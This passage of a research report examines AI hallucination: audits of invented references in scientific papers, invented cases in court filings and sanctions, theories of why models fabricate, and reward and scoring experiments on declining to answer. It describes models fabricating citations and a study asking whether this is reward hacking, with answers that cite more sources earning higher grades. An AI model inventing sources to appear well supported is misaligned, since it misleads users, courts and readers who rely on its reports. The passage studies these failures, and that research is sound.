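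The estimate could also be too low. It counts only invented titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented coauthors. And the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented title that authors copy from one another's reference lists can go uncounted. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers.

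Most of the affected papers have only a few invented references. The share of arXiv papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like carelessness by many authors than mass production of fake papers by a few. The affected papers also tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers.

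### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators decide which submissions to post, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that about 2.2% of the references were inventions by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were evidently rejecting many careless papers for other reasons. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation.

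The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained after journal review. This comparison includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it doesn't show how many invented references journals keep out by rejecting manuscripts.

Checks before publication may keep out many invented references. Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checking to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. For ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000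 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, but did not say how many papers that was.

### Why the Lancet audit gives lower numbers

Topaz also led an audit of published papers, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team checked almost 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

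These figures are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, even for the same collection of papers. For the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. If those papers had as many references as the average paper in the audit, about one in 7,700 of the references the team could check was invented. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27%, or about one in 370, which is roughly 20 times the Lancet team's rate.

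Most of the gap probably comes from which references the Lancet team could check. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that the audit covered only references with a PubMed number, which is 97.1 million out of 125.6 million. A work that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. Zhao and colleagues needed only a title to check a reference.

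The Lancet team also filtered its results strictly to avoid wrongly accusing authors. When they tested the system, 91% of the references it flagged were invented, but they did not measure how many invented references the system missed. The audit is therefore good evidence that thousands of specific references are fake, but weak evidence of how many fakes there are in total.

A smaller check supports the view that the total is higher. Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI's software rank more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers put out in 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 whose suspect references were genuine and 13 they could not settle. That is about one in 62 of all the publications ranked, compared with one in 458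 in the Lancet audit for the same year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because this sample covered all subjects, not just medicine. The reporters did not check several hundred other publications that the software had marked as risky, so the rate could be higher. Applied to all 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, one in 62 would mean more than 110,000 with an invented reference.

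The audits agree more closely on the trend, with both large ones showing a sharp rise from about the middle of 2024. *Nature* cites an analysis of nearly 18,000 computer science conference papers that found possibly invented references in about 0.3% of papers from 2024 and 2.6% of those from 2025.

### From a model's answer to a printed page

The audits can't show that authors catch more than 99% of invented references, even though the rate was 35.3% in the test of 2026 models and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The published rate also depends on how many references authors take from models. If 27% of the references a model supplies were invented, and authors took 1% of their references from models and checked none of them, 0.27% of published references would be invented. The rate would be the same if authors took 10% from models and caught nine out of ten inventions.

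Nobody knows how many references authors take from models or how many bad ones they delete before submitting, but some evidence suggests that many authors don't check their references. Tay cites *GhostCite* (2026), a study of papers on AI and computer security that included a survey of 97 researchers. Of those surveyed, 41.5% said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them.

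A published reference also doesn't show whether a model produced it, or which one. The Lancet team could not determine what caused the invented references it found. Some could come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fake or poor papers. Audits of published work therefore cannot rank models by reliability, and a fall in the rate they find could reflect better models, more use of search or more careful authors.

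### Invented cases in court filings

Models also invent court decisions, which can do damage quickly because a judge may rely on them. The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, the judge attached one of the fakes to the sanctions order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the text of the fake and linked the citations inside it, some of which led to other fakes. Both removed the text within days. They now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented cases and try not to link to the invented cases.

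Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated errors. Most involve invented cases, but some involve false quotations or misrepresented sources. The database held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

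The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise, though, as older cases are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at the end of December 2025 at 712. Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the earlier cases after 2025 ended. A similar addition to the latest quarters could erase much of the recent decline.

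The database also misses many invented references. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: courts overlook some fakes, they don't mention all those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts that rarely publish them. Still, 2,334 is small next to the 633,000 civil cases that Liu and colleagues say were pending in US federal courts in 2025. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

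People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases, according to UNC Law Library. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo or small practices. Most of the cases did not name the AI tool. Half of those that did named a version of ChatGPT, which may only reflect how many people use it.

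Legal citations are checked in much the same way as scientific ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, case numbers that belong to a different case, wrong page numbers, false quotations and real cases that do not support the argument. They planted such errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using legal databases and the web. It caught all the non-existent cases and 84% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

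### How archives, journals and courts have responded

arXiv has moved from moderation to punishment. Authors now face a one-year ban if a submission contains clear proof that they did not check a model's output, such as an invented reference. After the ban, they can post a paper only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced this on the social network X and in an interview with *Nature*, not on an official policy page.

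Journals disagree about what to do with papers already in print. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting every paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented references, and correct it otherwise. Of the affected papers, 91% had just one or two invented references, so most would be retracted under the first policy but might only be corrected under the second. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, which probably warrants retraction under either policy.

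Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real papers are a more important and harder problem than invented references, and that nobody can yet detect such citations reliably. Detecting them is the fourth check, which none of the large audits attempted.

Penalties for citing invented cases vary widely. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. In another New York case, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the cases himself, and two later filings contained more invented cases. The judge ruled against the client without a trial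 and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

After a clerk found false quotations in a draft that Claude had written, a Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a course on using AI.

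Some courts have since made checking an explicit duty. The Florida Supreme Court requires whoever signs a filing to vouch that the authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate (*Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The rule took effect on 15 June, and lower courts can also penalise people who represent themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that in November the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit went further and made human review mandatory for every filing prepared with AI.

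## Why models fill a gap with invented content

A model that lacks an answer often writes something plausible instead of saying so. For example, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer when asked what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. One answer was the name of an investment fund.

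Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, trace invented answers to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give useful answers, often by rewarding good ones. The researchers argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from admitting ignorance.

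### Generating an answer and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. Their proof compares generating a valid answer with recognising one. In the recognition task, a program has to label each answer valid or wrong. Half the answers are valid ones from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible wrong answers. Any language model can serve as this program, because it assigns a probability to every answer. It labels an answer valid if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers.

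The theorem links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a wrong answer, and the misclassification rate is how often it labels an answer incorrectly. The factor of 2 appears because valid and wrong answers each make up half of the recognition task. The next term is the ratio of possible valid answers to possible wrong ones, which is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense, by comparing the total probability the model gives to the answers it labels valid with how often those answers occur in the training text.

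Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the model labels them all as wrong, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid answers, which make up half the examples being classified. The theorem doubles this 50% error rate, then subtracts 1/364 and δ, which is zero here, to give an error rate of at least 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

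A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If the training text always gives a date where this model declines to answer, δ is 1 and the guaranteed minimum error rate disappears. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, rescaling that total would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes such improvements.

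The theorem therefore predicts errors wherever valid and wrong answers are hard to tell apart. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the theorem predicts errors on them. Cleaning up the training text or adding examples of people admitting ignorance would not be enough to prevent these errors, because the proof already assumes text without errors and allows for such admissions. However, the proof covers only pretrained models. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer more often than people do in the training text, which makes it less calibrated in this sense but more truthful.

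Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no model can be free of hallucination. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on, which means every model fails somewhere. But the proof counts anything other than the correct answer as a hallucination, even declining to answer. It also relies on correct answers chosen to make the models fail, so it can't be used to predict how often they will get an ordinary birthday or reference wrong.

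### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from how often each fact appears in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument uses an estimation method from the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird will be a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear once in the training text gives an estimate of the share of questions that will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all. The model may well remember birthdays it has seen once, but it can only guess the ones it has never seen, and most of its errors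 come from those guesses.

The full result has more corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ wrong answers − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *N* is the number of examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million birthday examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. A calibrated model can provably get close to the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be much higher.

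The theorem assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. They also cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The theory also fits everyday experience. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in training, but birthdays of little-known people are much harder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

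### Why models invent references to published work

Invented references are hard to explain with this theory, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a paper's details usually appear in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references.

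This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the extra errors occur because neural networks store exact records poorly. A database built from the same text would return each title and author list exactly, but a network has to reconstruct them from patterns spread across its parameters.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows how a model's design can cause errors, using an old type of language model that chose each word based only on the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Today's models use far more context but have other weaknesses. For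 example, most process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three each time.

Kalai and colleagues don't test this explanation on references, but Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence for it. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references in 20 areas of computer science and compared them with the real records, using each work's citation count as a rough guide to how often it appeared in training. Accuracy rose with citation count, and GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word only above about 1,200 citations, so a few mentions in training are far from enough for exact recall. Unlike a database, GPT-4.1 also mixed up papers with similar titles and authors, even famous ones.

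Within a reference, GPT-4.1 learned the title and first author earliest and needed much more repetition to learn the journal and numbers. This helps explain why the models Topaz and colleagues tested often named the right first author and invented the rest. But Niimi found that GPT-4.1 had hardly learned publication years, whereas the tested models nearly always got the year right when they named a real paper with a working identifier. They already knew those papers well, which may account for some of the difference.

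Citation counts are only a proxy for training data, and 100 references from one old model are not conclusive evidence. The format could also have encouraged invention. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which reports a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, notes that the instructions required JSON without explanations, so the model had no way to answer "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

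Post-training could teach models to admit these gaps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines the 40 it doesn't know, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and makes 36 errors. A leaderboard that shows only the number of correct answers will rank a model that guesses higher than one that declines.

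The researchers found a real case with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6. The researchers propose changing how tests score a model when it declines to answer.

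This kind of grading favours guessing, but how much it shapes the models people use is less clear. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, but don't measure the effect. Developers also sometimes accept a lower score for a more cautious model. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of Topaz and colleagues' requests for references.

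### Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can test the incentive argument more directly by training the same model with different rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with two small open models. Their right-or-wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Their three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, without access to documents:

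| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

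With the right-or-wrong reward, both models got more answers right but almost stopped declining to answer, so they also got more wrong. This is because the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If any guess is right, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely. If every guess is wrong, "I don't know" scores the same as the guesses, so training favors neither. The three-way reward instead scores declining higher than a wrong guess.

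In other experiments, the reward affected how often models declined to answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards stopped declining entirely. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a reward that scored admitting uncertainty as highly as a correct answer led Qwen3-8B to decline 55.2% of the questions in one set. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it answered only about 18% of the full set correctly.

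Changing the reward doesn't always have the intended effect. *KARL* also reports that training with a fixed three-way reward can collapse early, leaving a model that declines far too often and stops learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but a small Granite model ended up declining every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains mathematically why such training can break down.

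Together, these experiments are good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can make a model guess more. They involve small open models and mostly short factual questions, so they don't show how much of the invented content from frontier models comes from such rewards.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the same incentive in models that other developers had released. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An answer with a fake citation looks as well supported as one with a real citation, so a grader who doesn't check will reward both.

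Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before running the study. The 900 questions covered US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works, a third about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that do not exist. The study used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three families of open models. Each family had a pretrained base model and three later checkpoints, one after each stage of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question with four different prompts, which produced 43,200 answers.

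On the questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. Most of the increase came in the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base model after that stage and about 17 times after each of the next two. Because the stages that use preferences or rewards come later, imitating answers with sources may matter at least as much as the reward.

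Base models also had fewer chances to fabricate, because they rarely cited anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final version's. The low starting figure of 4.8% therefore doesn't mean that base models are careful.

In the clearest result, Naboulsi changed only the prompt, asking post-trained models for at least two citations, and the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they mostly stopped citing sources. To check whether longer answers were the cause, Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models then fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, so asking for citations had a much larger effect than asking for length.

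Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints. The effect on post-trained models was almost the same, but one addition, the Qwen2.5-72B base model, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models did. The fall in fabrication among base models is therefore not a general rule.

One of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because fake citations earn rewards, post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. Fabrication rose on all three kinds of question, with no significant extra rise on the obscure ones. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 checkpoints. This rose to 83% with 15 checkpoints, where the estimated increase was slightly smaller for obscure works than for the others.

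The absolute rates are uncertain. A language model with web search classified most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone labelled the samples used to test its accuracy. In the larger sample, of 150 citations, about 78% of those the model classified as fabricated were fabricated, and it detected about 78% of all the fabrications. Its classifications also shifted towards "fabricated" partway through the study. Under the original plan for checking citations, the rate after a request for sources was 57.2% instead of 73.7%. The difference between base and post-trained models was large in both analyses.

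Another, simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that has to supply two sources and can't look them up may invent them to comply, even if training never rewarded fabrication. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule this out, because it didn't vary the reward. In a separate test, a simple scoring program scored post-trained answers higher than base answers in 86% of pairs, but this advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A careless grader could therefore encourage fabrication just by rewarding answers with more sources.

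When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. The study included no frontier models.

### Stricter demands for references

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, varied the citation requirements for 36 academic-style documents generated with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. With no requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. Dropping the demand for references may therefore replace fake citations, which a reader can look up, with vague claims that are harder to check. The sample is small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

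In a larger study, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found that the kind of restriction matters. They put 144 questions to four models and searched two indexes for the 17,443 references the models returned. With the basic prompt, which asked for five references, they could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When they also required publication dates within a certain range, those shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. The models nearly always obeyed the date limits and formatted the references correctly.

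The date ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, which steered the models towards recent papers that had less time to appear in the training text. The drop could reflect missing knowledge as much as strictness. Asking for a literature survey with eight references improved Claude Sonnet's share, to 47.5%, and a broad survey may let a model cite papers that its training text covered well. The indexes also left many references unresolved. The researchers checked a sample of 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real.

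### Answering and declining inside the network

A model may have internal signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. They compared two scores from just before the model wrote its first token: the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, and the highest among tokens that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to do whichever had the higher score.

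The models leaned towards declining more often when a question had no answer, so they were detecting some sign of the problem. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Model averages ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each component of the network a dial that could weaken its output. They trained the dials to make the model answer answerable questions and decline the others, while adding pressure first to turn every dial up and then to turn them all down. Components whose dials stayed up despite the downward pressure were helping the model answer, and those whose dials stayed down despite the upward pressure were helping it decline. In a typical model, only about 5% of the components had a clear role in either.

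A network processes text in a series of layers, and the components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote declining. The declining components often acted too late and too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer. Making the answering components much stronger almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the output of the declining components was multiplied by 1,000.

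Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own. Mistaken refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components evidently contained useful information that did not affect the models' own choices.

The main study used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the program also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion. The study didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can't explain why a model invents a coauthor for a real paper.

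*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a circuit that may explain some invented content. The circuit makes a model decline to answer by default, but signs that the model recognises a person or thing switch it off. If the model recognises a name but knows little else about it, it may then answer anyway and invent the details. The researchers who found the circuit could cause both refusals and invented answers by intervening in it. A request for a reference by a familiar author might lead a model to invent one in the same way, though the review doesn't report a test of this.

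These two accounts differ on whether models decline to answer by default or as a late correction, and both may be right for different models or questions. Naboulsi found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model scored a fabricated citation higher than a real one in about 89% of pairs. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. This model seems to have a usable internal signal for fake citations, but the signal doesn't detect falsehoods in general, and it doesn't prove that the model recognises its citations as fake.

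### Which explanation fits which failure

The theory of rare facts works best for questions such as an obscure person's birthday, where the training text contains little or no relevant information. The difficulty of storing exact records better explains errors in references, especially when the title and first author are right and the other authors are wrong. A request for a fixed number of sources makes this worse because the model has to fill gaps to comply. A form that doesn't allow blank fields may have the same effect.

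The incentive to guess applies to all these cases because it affects whether a model declines to answer, not the information it has. It probably explains less of the invented content in ingredient lists, where the model has the source and little reason to guess.

The singleton result applies only to facts the model has to remember. It doesn't cover errors like copying cloves from the pumpkin pie into the apple pie list, which models might do even though the right ingredients are in the supplied text. How rare those ingredients were in training doesn't matter here. Kalai and colleagues' general theorem does cover such errors, because it applies both to errors that contradict the user's prompt and to errors about the outside world.

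A model that copies from the wrong recipe is more likely to have lost its place. Wen and colleagues' explanation for copying errors could apply, because after a phrase that appears in two recipes, the model can continue from either one. Bach's results support this kind of explanation, since adding sentences about ignoring the other recipes helped two of the models, even though those sentences contained no facts about apple pie.

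In a long document, a model may also invent content because its attention is spread too thinly, a problem Mohsin and colleagues describe. Attention is the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. The weights come from the same kind of formula that turns word scores into probabilities, and they always add up to 1. If the right token scores 5 points higher than each of 100 others, it gets 60% of the weight, but with 10,000 others, it gets 1.5%. Four short recipes are unlikely to cause this problem, but a long medical record might.

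Vanilla extract appears in none of the four recipes, so it probably comes from training. Apple pie recipes are common, so the cause could be too much exposure to a pattern, rather than too little, as with a rare fact. Testers can check whether an ingredient was copied from another recipe by deleting the other three recipes and repeating the request several times. If cloves still appear in the list, they can't have come from the pumpkin pie recipe.

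## Scoring a model on when it declines to answer

Most benchmarks reward guessing, but a tester can deduct points for wrong answers so that they score lower than blanks. The size of the deduction determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

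*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which happens when:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A tester can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and *L*/(1 + *L*) points for declining. With *L* at 3, declining earns 0.75 points, so a guess has a higher expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

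Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave far more wrong answers, so any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scores −5, so both do worse than a model that declines every question, which would score 0.

The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. For office work, the tester can estimate the penalty from how long each outcome takes to fix. If a clerk needs two minutes to fill in a blank field but 20 minutes to trace and repair a wrong value, the model should fill in the field only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 9.

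### Telling the model how the test is scored

Testers who deduct points for wrong answers usually do so without telling the model beforehand, so it can't adjust how readily it guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A student who knows that wrong answers lose marks will guess less, and a model might too.

They tried this on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. These are the results without and with the check:

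| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut correct answers by ten points, and an accuracy leaderboard would show only that loss. When the penalty is applied, all four models score higher with the check than without it.

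The penalty produces this reversal even if the model isn't told about it. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also helps, because models can then adjust their behavior. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

An ordinary accuracy test understates how many questions a cautious model can answer correctly. Accuracy rises when the prompt says that wrong answers carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the prompt said nothing about scoring. When it was told to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, moving it past o4-mini, at 20.2%.

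Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9. With a penalty of *L*, a score is above zero only if more than *L*/(1 + *L*) of the answers given are right. So with a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, although the instructions told the models to decline if they were less than 75% sure. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

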